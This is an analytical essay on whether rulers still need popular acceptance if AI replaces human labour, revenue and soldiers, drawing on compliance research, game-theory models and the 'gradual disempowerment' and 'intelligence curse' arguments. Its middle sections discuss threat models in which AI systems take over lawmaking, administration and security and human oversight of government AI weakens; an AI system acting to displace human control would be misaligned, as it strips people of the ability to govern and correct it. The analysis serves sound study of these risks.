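# Whether Acceptance Still Matters When People Can No Longer Resist

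## What the compliance argument for participation says and assumes

The compliance argument for participation is a practical case for giving people a say in the decisions that bind them. People who take part in a decision are more willing to accept it, people who accept it tend to comply, and decisions work better when people comply. Researchers have looked for these effects among farmers who share irrigation water, taxpayers in Swiss cantons, workers in firms and students in laboratories. Other reasons for participation, such as the information ordinary people contribute or the respect shown by giving them a vote, can hold whether or not anyone complies.

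Here, participation means having any part in making a decision, from a hearing to a vote or a veto. Acceptance is a person's willingness to treat a decision as one to go along with, whether or not they like it. Compliance is doing what a decision requires, for any reason, including fear. The power-holder is whoever makes the decision, whether a ruler, a governing group, a company or an automated system.

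Those in power have usually had reason to care about acceptance, because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If artificial intelligence supplied the work, revenue and soldiers instead, those in power might lose little if people refused to cooperate, and it is unclear how much of the compliance argument would still hold.

### Why people comply

States require people to pay taxes but cannot check every taxpayer, so they also rely on people's willingness to pay. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) calls this "quasi-voluntary compliance". The law requires people to pay, and they do so because they have confidence in the government and feel an obligation to it. She uses the term "contingent consent" when the law leaves people free to refuse, as when a government asks for military volunteers. In both cases, people judge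 the government by whether it keeps its promises, whether its procedures are fair by the norms of the place and time, and whether it can and will punish free-riders, who take the benefits without contributing.

The same obedience can come from different beliefs. On Levi's account, a person who thinks the government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate complies only under coercion. Someone who trusts it complies if she believes it will make free-riders comply too. Someone who also thinks it is legitimate, meaning that it has widely accepted justifications for who rules and what they do, complies without coercion or assurance about other people. These beliefs affect how much the power-holder has to spend on enforcement, because a distrustful population needs policing throughout, while one that thinks the government is legitimate needs very little.

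A ruler with no interest in fairness might still make concessions to gain acceptance. In *Of Rule and Revenue*, her 1988 book on taxation, Levi studies rulers who balance the revenue they extract against taxpayers' compliance. Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu (2022), in a review also titled *Of Rule and Revenue*, describe her theory as one of predatory rule, in which rulers want income for their personal ends but face limits.

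The Canadian government met such a limit in both world wars, when anglophone Canadians volunteered in high numbers but francophone Canadians resisted. Levi argues that francophones resisted because they saw that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, feared serving under English-only orders, and believed the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. She also lists quieter kinds of refusal, including shirking, tax evasion, property damage and resistance to vaccination. These are hard to interpret because, for example, some tax evaders are protesting and others are merely greedy.

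The best-known evidence that fairness produces obedience comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. In the spring of 1984 he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and a year later he interviewed a random sample of 804 of them again. He asked what they thought of the police and the courts, what dealings they had with them, and how far they obeyed the law. People who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to comply, and Tyler traced this belief to fair procedure, which need not mean a favourable result. A fair procedure includes the chance to state one's case, which is the weakest form of participation. An obvious weakness of the survey is that respondents reported their own lawbreaking. The analysis of actual encounters with the law also rested on smaller numbers, 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second. *Blue Water Crime* (1998), a study of compliance among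 fishermen, lists three other studies from the 1980s and 1990s that relate perceived legitimacy to compliance.

Levi, Tyler and Sacks (2012), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, combine the two lines of work. They argue that a government can expect more cooperation in voting, volunteering and paying taxes when people accept its right to govern. Levi adds that compliance gives the government the means to provide more, which strengthens its legitimacy and brings further compliance. She and her co-authors found support for this "virtuous circle" in African survey data, but the surveys recorded only whether people said they were willing to pay their taxes, not whether they paid them.

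### Whether a say changes behaviour

Levi's research with John Ahlquist on unions in the United States and Australia gives an example of participation producing acceptance. Some dockworkers risked their pay, their jobs and even jail by refusing to load ships in support of causes that brought them no benefit, such as opposition to apartheid in South Africa. Leaders were more successful at getting members to do this in unions where everyone voted on officers and contracts and where members debated what to do. Not all of these members agreed with the union's decision, but virtually all went along with it.

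Cases like this leave the cause uncertain, because the members may have been cooperative to begin with and set up a democratic union for that reason. The same doubt applies to the finding that Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to remove this doubt.

They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, paired at random within their group. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. The students then voted on whether to fine lone defectors, which would cut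 their payoff from 60 to 48. With the fine, cooperating is the best choice if the probability that the partner cooperates exceeds 30/32, or about 94%, but mutual defection also remains stable.

After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted. The experimenters could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, and who differed only in whether their group or the computer had chosen the rule.

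Of the students who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round when the vote had brought it in, against 58% when the computer had imposed it. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when students chose it and by 36 when the computer imposed it, for the mix of voters in groups that adopted it. They also tested whether the vote worked merely by revealing that others favoured cooperation. In new sessions with 148 students, the computer imposed the fine but told some groups that at least two of their four members had voted for it. In those groups, 62.5% of yes-voters cooperated. On these figures, information about other people's votes accounts for about a fifth of the gap between 58% and 82%.

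The results are less encouraging among students who had voted against the fine. In the first round, 41% of them cooperated when their group had chosen the fine and 42% when the computer had imposed it. For some rounds afterwards, cooperation was around 30 points higher under a chosen fine, partly because these students kept meeting partners who cooperated, but the gap then faded. The groups are small, with only 17 such students under a chosen fine. Still, a power-holder most needs the acceptance of people who lose a vote, and here voting on the fine did not make them more cooperative at first.

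The effect may also depend on the kind of task. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirms the effect in the original data using a different statistical method. But it finds no effect in an experiment where people did real work and nobody's pay depended on others' effort. One explanation is that a vote changes what people expect of one another, so it matters most when compliance is worthwhile only if others comply too. Levi's trusting citizen, who pays as long as free-riders also have to pay, is in that position.

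The economist Benjamin Olken ran a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, reported in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010). Each village was to propose two projects, such as a road or a water system, for funding from a national development programme. One proposal came from the village at large and the other from its women. In 32 villages, representatives chose the projects as usual, at meetings attended by about 48 people on average. Olken randomly assigned the other 17 villages to hold plebiscites in which all adults could vote. Turnout averaged 79%, roughly twenty times the attendance at a meeting.

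The plebiscites did not change the types of general project that villages chose, but they made villagers more satisfied with the choice. The share who said the project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food to building it rose by 17 points. Most of the rise in satisfaction remained when Olken controlled for the project's type, location and fit with each respondent's preferences, so better projects explain little of it. For the women's project, on which only women voted, satisfaction rose among women and hardly at all among men.

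These results come from a survey of about five people per village. The study ended before construction, so it measured only whether villagers intended to help. The effects were also weaker in richer villages, and in the richest villages sampled, plebiscites did not affect perceived fairness. Approval of the village head and the president did not change, which suggests that villagers came to accept the decision without changing their minds about the authorities.

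The two experiments make it fairly likely that a vote raises acceptance in small groups, and the Brown experiment is evidence that a vote also affects behaviour. Both are much weaker evidence about nations, and Dal Bó and colleagues think it is unclear how far their result applies to a state.

### What refusal costs the power-holder

Even if participation raises acceptance, the compliance argument gives power-holders a reason to want acceptance only if refusal would harm them. The argument therefore depends on the leverage premise, the assumption that people have leverage over those who decide. Leverage is the ability to harm decision-makers by withholding something they need or disrupting what they do. The Indonesian villagers had a little leverage, since villages usually offered some unpaid labour as part of a proposal, and people who disliked the project could stay at home.

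A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on this premise. Let *q0* be the chance that people accept a decision without participation and *q1* the chance with it. Assume that people who do not accept the decision resist it. Let *s* be the chance that their resistance succeeds, *H* the damage successful resistance does to the power-holder, and *C* what the power-holder loses through participation, including the time and money spent on consulting people and whatever it gives up by deciding differently. This loss can be considerable, because voters may reject useful rules. At Brown, 129 of the 276 students voted against a fine that would have made cooperation easier to sustain.

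Without participation the expected damage is (1 − *q0*) × *s* × *H*. With participation it is (1 − *q1*) × *s* × *H*, and the power-holder also pays *C*. The gain from participation is the difference:

(*q1* − *q0*) × *s* × *H* − *C*

As an illustration, suppose *q0* = 0.5, *q1* = 0.8, *H* = 100 and *C* = 5. If resistance succeeds four times in ten, participation saves 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 and costs 5, a gain of 7. If resistance succeeds one time in ten, participation saves 3 and still costs 5, a loss of 2. The gain falls to zero when *s*, the probability that resistance succeeds, is 5/30, or about 0.167. On this argument, the power-holder therefore has no reason to offer participation even when people can still resist successfully one time in eight.

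Forms of participation with lower costs last longer as leverage declines. Suppose a consultation has a cost of 1 and raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.1. It benefits the power-holder whenever *s* is above 0.1, and benefits the power-holder more than the vote in the example when *s* is between 0.1 and 0.2. A calculating power-holder who is losing leverage would therefore first replace votes with consultations and later drop the consultations too.

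The formula so far treats failed resistance as free, and it is not. Someone has to pay the police, repair the damage and go without the work of people in prison. Call the cost of putting down failed resistance *K*. The gain becomes:

(*q1* − *q0*) × [*s* × *H* + (1 − *s*) × *K*] − *C*

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Gain if *K* = 0 | Gain if *K* = 10 | Gain if *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
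| 0.1 | −2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 0 | −5 | −2 | 1 |

With *K* at 20, participation is worthwhile even when resistance is certain to fail, because a population that cannot win still has leverage if suppressing it takes a lot of resources. The leverage premise fails only if resistance is both unlikely to succeed and takes few resources to suppress.

The calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that everyone who rejects a decision resists it. People who expect to lose may instead comply out of resignation. The power-holder then gets compliance without acceptance and has even less reason to consult them.

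### A motive for the power-holder and a reason for everyone

The compliance argument has two readings, and the loss of leverage affects them differently. The first is a prediction that power-holders will let people take part when it is in their own interest. Levi's account of predatory rulers fits this reading, as does the formula, in which every quantity is a gain or a loss to the power-holder. On this reading, participation will shrink if people lose their leverage, unless habit, law or conviction keeps it in place.

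The other reading is a claim about what makes an outcome better, and everyone's losses count, including those of the people who resist. Suppose that resistance is hopeless and that when it is suppressed, the power-holder loses nothing but the people lose 60, in injuries and prison terms. With the other numbers as before, the power-holder loses 5 by allowing participation. Participation also prevents an expected loss to the people of 0.3 × 60 = 18, so society as a whole gains 13.

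Compliance can matter in this second sense even where nobody resists politically. A vaccination campaign works only if people come to be vaccinated. If they stay away because they distrust it, more of them fall ill, which is a worse outcome even if their ruler needs neither their labour nor their taxes. Their health is still a reason to win them over, even though the ruler has lost a motive for doing so.

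This reading has its own weakness, which is that compliance helps a decision achieve its aim even when the aim is bad. A government that wins full acceptance for an unjust war will fight it more effectively. Better compliance therefore improves the outcome only when the decision was worth carrying out. And when a decision needs nothing from the people it affects, and they submit quietly, their compliance contributes nothing to the outcome. Anyone who thinks their acceptance still matters then needs another reason for thinking so.

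## The claim that AI will end states' dependence on their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could supply the revenue, work and security that states now get from their people, and that states would then have much less reason to serve them. Governments and companies would replace people with AI because it does the job better or at lower cost, and human influence over economies, states and culture would shrink step by step, a process the paper calls gradual disempowerment. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning it.

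### What states need from people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that states serve their people partly because they depend on them. A competitive economy needs educated workers, and an army recruited from the whole population needs motivated soldiers. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that such needs led states to fund schools and extend political rights. Dictators answer to fewer people, but they still need human police and have to guard against uprisings and coups.

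If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of a government's tax revenue. The government would then gain less from educating its people or helping them find productive work.

AI could also replace the people who keep governments in power. Today, a government cannot do too much harm to the groups it recruits soldiers and police from, because the security forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grew large enough to threaten it.

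Law and administration depend on people too, because officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply a rule. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over much of this work, including drafting laws and perhaps deciding court cases. If the law became more complex as a result, people might need AI's help to understand it or to challenge a decision.

Governments have several reasons to make these changes. AI can process more information than human officials and may eventually cost less. A country that kept people in charge of its defence or economy might fall behind rivals that did not. AI systems that work as intended also do not take bribes, build their own followings or disobey out of conscience.

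If all this happened, the gain from participation would fall quickly, because AI would reduce several terms of the formula at once. Losing people's taxes and labour would do the power-holder less damage, which would lower *H*, and better surveillance would lower *s*. If both halved, the expected damage from successful resistance, *s* × *H*, would fall by three quarters. Cheaper policing would lower *K*, so people who could not win would also have less leverage.

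AI might not replace office workers and soldiers at the same time. Software alone can do office work, but replacing soldiers and police also takes robots. A government could fund itself for years by taxing AI companies while still relying on human soldiers, and people would keep some leverage during that time.

### Votes that continue but matter less

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what people want. They separate explicit control, such as voting, from implicit alignment, which comes from a state's reliance on people's work and thought. A government might keep schools open because voters demand it (explicit control) or because it needs skilled workers to tax (implicit alignment). If AI did the work, only the voters' demand would keep the schools open. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment may matter more than elections, and that people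 overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

They also expect elections to have less effect. Politicians might still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards might still meet but be unable to follow what the government's AI systems were doing, or need other AI systems to explain it. Voters could still replace the government, but this would change less of what the state did.

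The argument is weak here because votes would not necessarily stop working once states no longer needed people, even if that need was why states extended the vote. A politician who loses an election loses office whether or not the voters pay tax. Elections would lose their effect only if someone ignored the results, manipulated what voters believe or moved decisions out of elected officials' reach. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the last two, such as the money AI companies could spend on influencing policy and public opinion. These reasons suggest that elections would come under pressure, but some countries' institutions might withstand it.

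The outcome could be more or less severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well, with less crime and better public services, but have little influence over how they are governed. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to keep basic freedoms or even meet basic needs. The state might treat them as a threat, and AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, making necessities expensive even in a rich economy.

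Relative disempowerment is the harder case for the compliance argument. People would have little to resist, and they might readily comply with a government that served them well. Anyone who objected to losing influence could not point to bad results. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues imagine, elected leaders might gradually lose control of major decisions too.

### The intelligence curse and the comparison with oil states

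Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *Intelligence Curse*, but they focus mainly on people who remain in control of states and companies and stop investing in everyone else. They argue that the powerful look after ordinary people because ordinary people generate taxes and profits, and because they can help to remove the powerful by voting or threatening revolt. AI that replaced human labour would take away the first reason, so spending on schools, wages and welfare would no longer bring a return.

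The name refers to the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to harm a country's government, growth or peace. Drago and Laine compare a future state that lives on AI income to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from rents such as oil income and little from taxing its people's work. They note that corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rose towards what oil provides in a country like Saudi Arabia, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

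Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it has spread the benefits widely. Some Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt, but Drago and Laine doubt that AI-funded autocracies would do the same. A ruler who made concessions under threat could withdraw them later, and AI would make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

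Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, also compared AI-funded states with petrostates in *Foreign Policy* in 2026. A column about his article, published in the South Korean newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun*, traces modern democracy to bargaining over taxes and labour, and says petrostates never had to bargain this way. In Qatar, oil and gas provide about 40% of national income and 80% of government revenue but only 2% of jobs, and foreigners hold most of those. AI could have a similar effect, since it also needs a lot of capital at the start and few workers afterwards, and a few companies dominate it.

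In *The AI curse*, Holmes (2026), a law professor at New York University, makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He argues that AI can weaken democracy just by making elites need ordinary people less, even if those people remain useful. But in one of his historical examples, rich people in industrial cities paid for sewers and clean water because disease spread from poor districts to their own. The rich would still depend on the health of the poor in this way if machines did all the work.

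### Where AI differs from oil

The resource curse has several causes, and some have little to do with whether a government needs its people. Frankel, in *Is US facing resource curse?*, lists unstable commodity prices and the damage that a resource boom does to manufacturing, along with two political effects, disorder and entrenched autocracy. As part of his point about autocracy, he notes that a government with oil has less need for taxes. Poor growth in oil countries is therefore weak support for the intelligence curse, since price swings or a decline in manufacturing may cause much of that poor growth. The comparison depends on how oil income changes the way governments treat their people.

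Rulers can pay soldiers with oil money, but they still need soldiers. Some Gulf rulers have reduced their dependence on their own people by hiring foreigners. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky gives examples in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis and bars Shia citizens from its armed forces. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Foreign troops have no local following, but they can still refuse orders or go home. The comparison with oil understates what AI could do in this respect, because a state with autonomous weapons might need neither its own people nor foreigners to fight for it.

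Oil states sell much of their oil abroad, so a ruler can stay rich while the rest of the economy does badly. AI companies may earn much of their money at home, so a government that taxed them would have some interest in keeping domestic customers able to pay. But people living on government payments would gain little leverage from this, since they would be spending money the government had given them. Holmes adds that demand in an automated economy could come from exports, credit or the government's own purchases.

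Oil prices fall and wells run dry, so oil states have reason to develop other industries, which may need their people's skills. Drago and Laine argue that AI gives no such reason, because it does not run out. AI income could still shrink, for example if competition drove down prices. But even then, a government would gain little from training workers if machines could do the same jobs for less.

AI could also make repression cheaper, whereas oil only helps pay for it. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six AI systems used for mass surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information. They conclude that such systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices and reduce their cost. The systems come from both democracies and dictatorships, and include cameras that read number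 plates in the United States.

Officials may resist these tools when the tools threaten them. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The bureaucrats could apply this pressure because the state still needed them, and a government that had automated their jobs would not face the same pressure.

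### Whether abundance would make rulers generous

Wealth from AI might be so great that even a fairly selfish ruler would share some of it. Giving each of 10 million people $20,000 a year would cost $200 billion, which is half the annual income of a government that takes in $400 billion but only 5% if it takes in $4 trillion. A little goodwill, or a small fear of unrest, might then be enough to keep everyone comfortable. Greenspun (2026) makes a similar prediction in the blog post *AI economy terminates as petrostate?*, pointing out that the rulers of petrostates usually house and feed their citizens with whatever money elites have not stolen.

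Abundance makes welfare cheaper to provide, but it does not make power easier to share in the same way. A ruler can pay everyone an income without letting them decide anything, and the richer the state becomes, the more the ruler loses by giving up control of it. Cheaper welfare therefore makes absolute disempowerment less likely but does much less to prevent relative disempowerment.

The payments could even reduce people's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a government provides most of people's income, they depend on it more than it depends on them. The government could threaten to cut off that income, and people would have no taxes or labour to withhold in return. Holmes thinks people in such a society would keep their rights only as long as the government chose to let them.

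### Holding territory against a hostile population

In 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong debated whether machines could control a population that refused to be governed. The debate began with *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, which links the rise of modern democracy partly to guns. Armoured horsemen had given military power to a small elite, but guns made large numbers of ordinary men militarily important. The post suggests that mass-produced smart weapons could reverse this. Governments might no longer need popular support to produce weapons, and robots would follow orders that human soldiers might refuse.

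Some commenters questioned the history. One pointed out that pikes, longbows and guns had convincingly challenged cavalry by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Another argued that democracy depends on whether the most effective soldiers come from a group large enough to need a vote and organised enough to demand one. If they are right, the rifle alone does not explain why people gained rights, and its becoming less important would not be enough to end those rights.

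The main objection came from a commenter who argued that the hard part of occupying territory is persuading the inhabitants to accept the government, and that robots are no better at this than soldiers. The commenter said that insurgents can cut off access to most of an area's resources, and that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner is willing to kill or displace it. The commenter also thought that a government that shoots protesters risks having to occupy its own country, and estimated that governments lose such contests 5 to 20% of the time.

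The commenter gave no source for that range, but it includes the break-even point of about 17% from the earlier example that assumed failed resistance did no harm. A ruler would gain from offering participation at a 20% risk but not at a 5% risk.

Other commenters replied that a ruler who wants only minerals and machines does not need people to accept the government, as long as robots can guard the sites. Whether they are right depends partly on geography, since a remote mine is easier to fence off than power lines and roads that run through cities. It also depends on how many people the ruler still needs to build and operate the robots. Past insurgencies are a poor guide to this question because the occupying armies were made up of people.

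A further reply argued that the objection depends on whether the ruler is willing to kill. If people are safe only because their ruler would not order a massacre, they are relying on the ruler's conscience and have little leverage. In the past, a ruler who gave that order also had to find soldiers who would carry it out. The objection is therefore convincing for rulers who want to avoid mass killing, since they would still have reason to seek acceptance, but much less so for a ruler who has no such scruples and an army of machines.

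The original post also predicts that governments will find mass protests easier to ignore, while individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems. Leverage would then shift from the public to a few people with rare skills. A government could try to buy off or arrest those people, so their ability to cause disruption would not necessarily give it a reason to consult everyone else.

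### Whether AI would make rulers more secure

Dictators need capable staff, but capable staff are more dangerous if they turn against their ruler. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Foreign Affairs* that AI seems to solve this problem by monitoring or replacing subordinates. But people have to build and maintain the AI systems, and the ruler cannot easily judge their work. Engineers who sided with a rival could delay warnings of a coup or turn off a recognition system at a critical moment. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned them.

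When computer specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. These concessions fit the leverage premise well because they went to workers whose departure would hurt the state rather than to the public as a whole.

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and have to rent it from foreign companies. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which gives the United States government influence over a service the Emirates plan to rely on. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A state that replaced its officials with rented AI could lose much of its administration in the same way.

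In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist Kaire suggests that AI could create a new business elite that depends on the ruler for its success. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Such companies could give a leader an alternative to the party officials and officers he now relies on. Kaire says it is too early to know how far this will go.

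Ordinary people may gain from AI too. Steve Feldstein argues in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI makes repression faster and more efficient but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that AI could tighten autocrats' control, though he thinks China may be overconfident about its ability to control AI. A column in the Oman Observer predicts that AI will at first make both very closed and very open societies more fragile, and may later strengthen autocracies as control over the best models becomes concentrated.

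A ruler can be insecure and still ignore the public. If the threat comes from engineers or foreign suppliers, the ruler has reason to satisfy them. Ordinary people benefit only if those engineers or suppliers take their side, or if rivals for power compete for public support. Gunitsky's objection also depends on AI systems continuing to need human engineers, and he mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects the systems to become fully autonomous soon.

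### Whether voters could protect themselves

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* is more hopeful about Americans. The machines of the industrial revolution could do much of the work people did at the time, yet people still have plenty of work. If AI does destroy many jobs, it will also increase tax revenue, which American voters could have the government redistribute. Many of the people most worried about disempowerment may therefore be among the best protected. People in other countries would be less safe, because they cannot vote in American elections or claim a share of American taxes.

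Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about work by arguing that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, while AI may eventually do those too. Their answer to the point about votes is weaker, since a democracy that still works when AI wealth arrives could choose to share it. But that choice would be hard to make last. Voters might win generous payments while the state still needs them, and a later government that no longer needed them could cancel the payments at little risk to itself.

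## Formal models of when rulers need consent

The fear that a government will break its promises once it no longer needs its people rests on assumptions about what rulers want and what people can do to them. Formal models in game theory make such assumptions explicit. Game theorists specify the players, their choices and the payoff from each outcome, then work out what the players would do if they all pursued their own interests. In some models of rulers and their people, the people's leverage is the power to withdraw work, money or support. In others, it is the power to revolt, which people could keep even if nobody needed their work.

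### Exit, voice and loyalty

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman into a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax or removing a civil right. The citizen can exit, which covers any withdrawal of support, such as emigrating, moving savings abroad, working less or voting for the opposition. She can use voice, which means protesting or lobbying to get back what was taken. Or she can stay loyal, which means carrying on as before. She may do so only because she has no alternative, so loyalty in this model means compliance, not acceptance.

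The citizen gets *E* from exit and 0 from staying loyal, and using voice lowers her payoff by *c*. The government values her loyalty at *L*. If she uses voice, the government can return the benefit, which leaves it with *L*, or ignore her. If it ignores her and she exits, it keeps the benefit, worth 1, but loses her loyalty. If it ignores her and she stays, it keeps both, worth 1 + *L* in total.

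The government therefore gives way only if the citizen would be better off leaving than putting up with the loss (*E* above 0) and the government values her loyalty more than what it took (*L* above 1). The table shows what happens when complaining lowers her payoff by 0.2.

| Citizen's payoff from exit (*E*) | Value of her loyalty (*L*) | Government's payoff if it gives way | Government's payoff if it ignores her | Result |
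|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | She complains and gets the benefit back |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | She leaves without complaining |
| −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | She stays and bears the loss |

East Germany shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a government depends on its people. The Berlin Wall kept East Germans from leaving after 1961, and for decades most observers thought the regime was stable and needed little popular support. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans could leave again. They began to protest, and the government eventually gave way. In Clark and colleagues' interpretation, the government had always depended on its citizens but could ignore them while they could not leave.

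A government that foresees this will not take the benefit away from people whom it needs and who can leave. The people with the most leverage may therefore never have to protest, so the number of protests is a poor measure of leverage.

If AI replaced people's work, *L* would fall. The game sets the value of the disputed benefit at 1, but the government would return a benefit of any size only if it valued loyalty more. A government that values loyalty at 10 will give up anything worth less than 10 to it. If that value falls to 2, the government will still make small concessions but refuse large ones. People would then lose their say over major decisions before they lost minor services.

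The game leaves out some of the leverage citizens can have. Clark and colleagues assume that a protest harms the government equally whether or not it gives way, so the harm does not affect its decision. A blockade that ends only when the government gives way does affect that decision, and in this game it would have to count as a form of exit. Clark and colleagues also assume that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together.

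Uncertainty can help weak citizens. A government that cannot tell who is able to leave may give way to people who are bluffing. Better surveillance would remove this advantage.

The model also shows that a government's dependence on some people does not protect everyone else. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments preyed on the general population but looked after industries that relied on sophisticated technology and skilled people, who could have gone elsewhere.

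### When revolt pays and when it brings the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) models a rich elite governing a poor majority whose only leverage is the ability to revolt. The poor can revolt only in some years. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. The poor then permanently share what remains among themselves, and the rich lose everything. To prevent this, the elite can pay the poor while keeping power, or give them the vote, which lets the poor majority set taxes from then on.

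Suppose there are *n* poor people who each earn *y*, that the whole economy produces *Y*, and that a fraction *m* of it survives a revolt. After a revolt each poor person gets *mY*/*n*. Revolt beats doing nothing when:

*mY*/*n* > *y*, or equivalently *m* > *ny*/*Y*

The right-hand side of the second version is the poor's present share of total income, so the poor gain from revolt when the fraction of the economy that survives it is larger than that share.

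In a society of 80 poor people who earn 10 each and 20 rich people who earn 110 each, total income is 3,000, and the poor have 27% of it. If 40% of the economy survives a revolt, the 80 poor people are left with 1,200, or 15 each. That is more than they earn now, so the elite has to offer them something better.

In the model, people can move their income out of reach when taxes are too high, which limits how much anyone can redistribute. If the highest workable tax is 40% and the proceeds are shared equally, a poor person has 18 every year under democracy. Under elite rule she has at most 18 in years when revolt threatens and 10 in other years, because the elite has no reason to redistribute without that threat.

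This is a commitment problem, because the poor cannot believe a promise that the elite will later gain by breaking. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained that year's prize in economics, which it gave to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, it said that bad institutions often persist in their models because of a commitment problem. The vote solves the problem here because it lets the poor set taxes after the danger to the elite has passed.

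A frequent threat of revolt can therefore make rulers less likely to extend the vote. If the poor can revolt in most years, they can expect regular payments, which are enough to keep the peace. Payments may not be enough when the chance to revolt is rare, because the poor know they will soon stop. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it.

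In the original article, the elite gives the vote if the chance of a threat in any year is below a single threshold, and makes payments if it is higher. With the numbers above, and with income a year away counting for 90% of income now, that threshold is 58%. Acemoglu and Robinson published a correction in a 2018 working paper with the same main title, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction in the *Journal of Politics*, identifies the corrected result as the proposition that contains this threshold.

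The example shows a difficulty with the threshold. If the poor were sure of getting the vote at the next threat, they might accept a payment now and wait. The table shows the average yearly income, on the same 90% basis, from each of their options in a year when they can revolt.

| Chance of a threat in any year | Payments at every threat, never the vote | Payment now, the vote at the next threat | Revolt | What the elite does |
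|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.2 | 13.3 | 15 | Gives the vote now |
| 30% | 13.0 | 16.6 | 15 | Uncertain |
| 80% | 16.6 | 17.8 | 15 | Makes payments and keeps power |

In the middle row, the elite could safely put off the vote once but not every time, so the outcome is uncertain. The vote is certain only when the chance of a threat is below about 12%. The main idea still holds, because rare threats favour the vote and frequent ones favour payments.

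If the threat disappears for good, an elite that still holds power gives the poor neither payments nor the vote. The model doesn't apply to existing democracies, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take voting rights back. They argue that people are relatively hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties.

If that assumption fails, the rich may have reason to stage a coup. In the example, each of the 20 rich people has 78 a year under democracy instead of 110, so together they lose 640 a year. On the same 90% basis, ending that loss permanently is worth 6,400 to them, so they would gain from a coup that cost them less. Part of the cost of a coup today is the risk that people will resist it, and that risk would disappear once they no longer could. Courts, parties and officials' loyalty to the constitution might still make a coup too costly. The model therefore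 gives a reason to doubt that new democracies would appear without a threat of revolt, and a weaker reason to worry that existing ones would be overthrown.

AI would have a different effect in this model than in the last one. The poor never strike here, so the elite would not lose a reason to share if it stopped needing their work. Losing that work would make revolt more attractive to the poor. If AI cut each poor person's earnings from 10 to 2 while total income stayed at 3,000, the poor would have about 5% of income, and they would gain from revolt if more than that share of the economy survived it.

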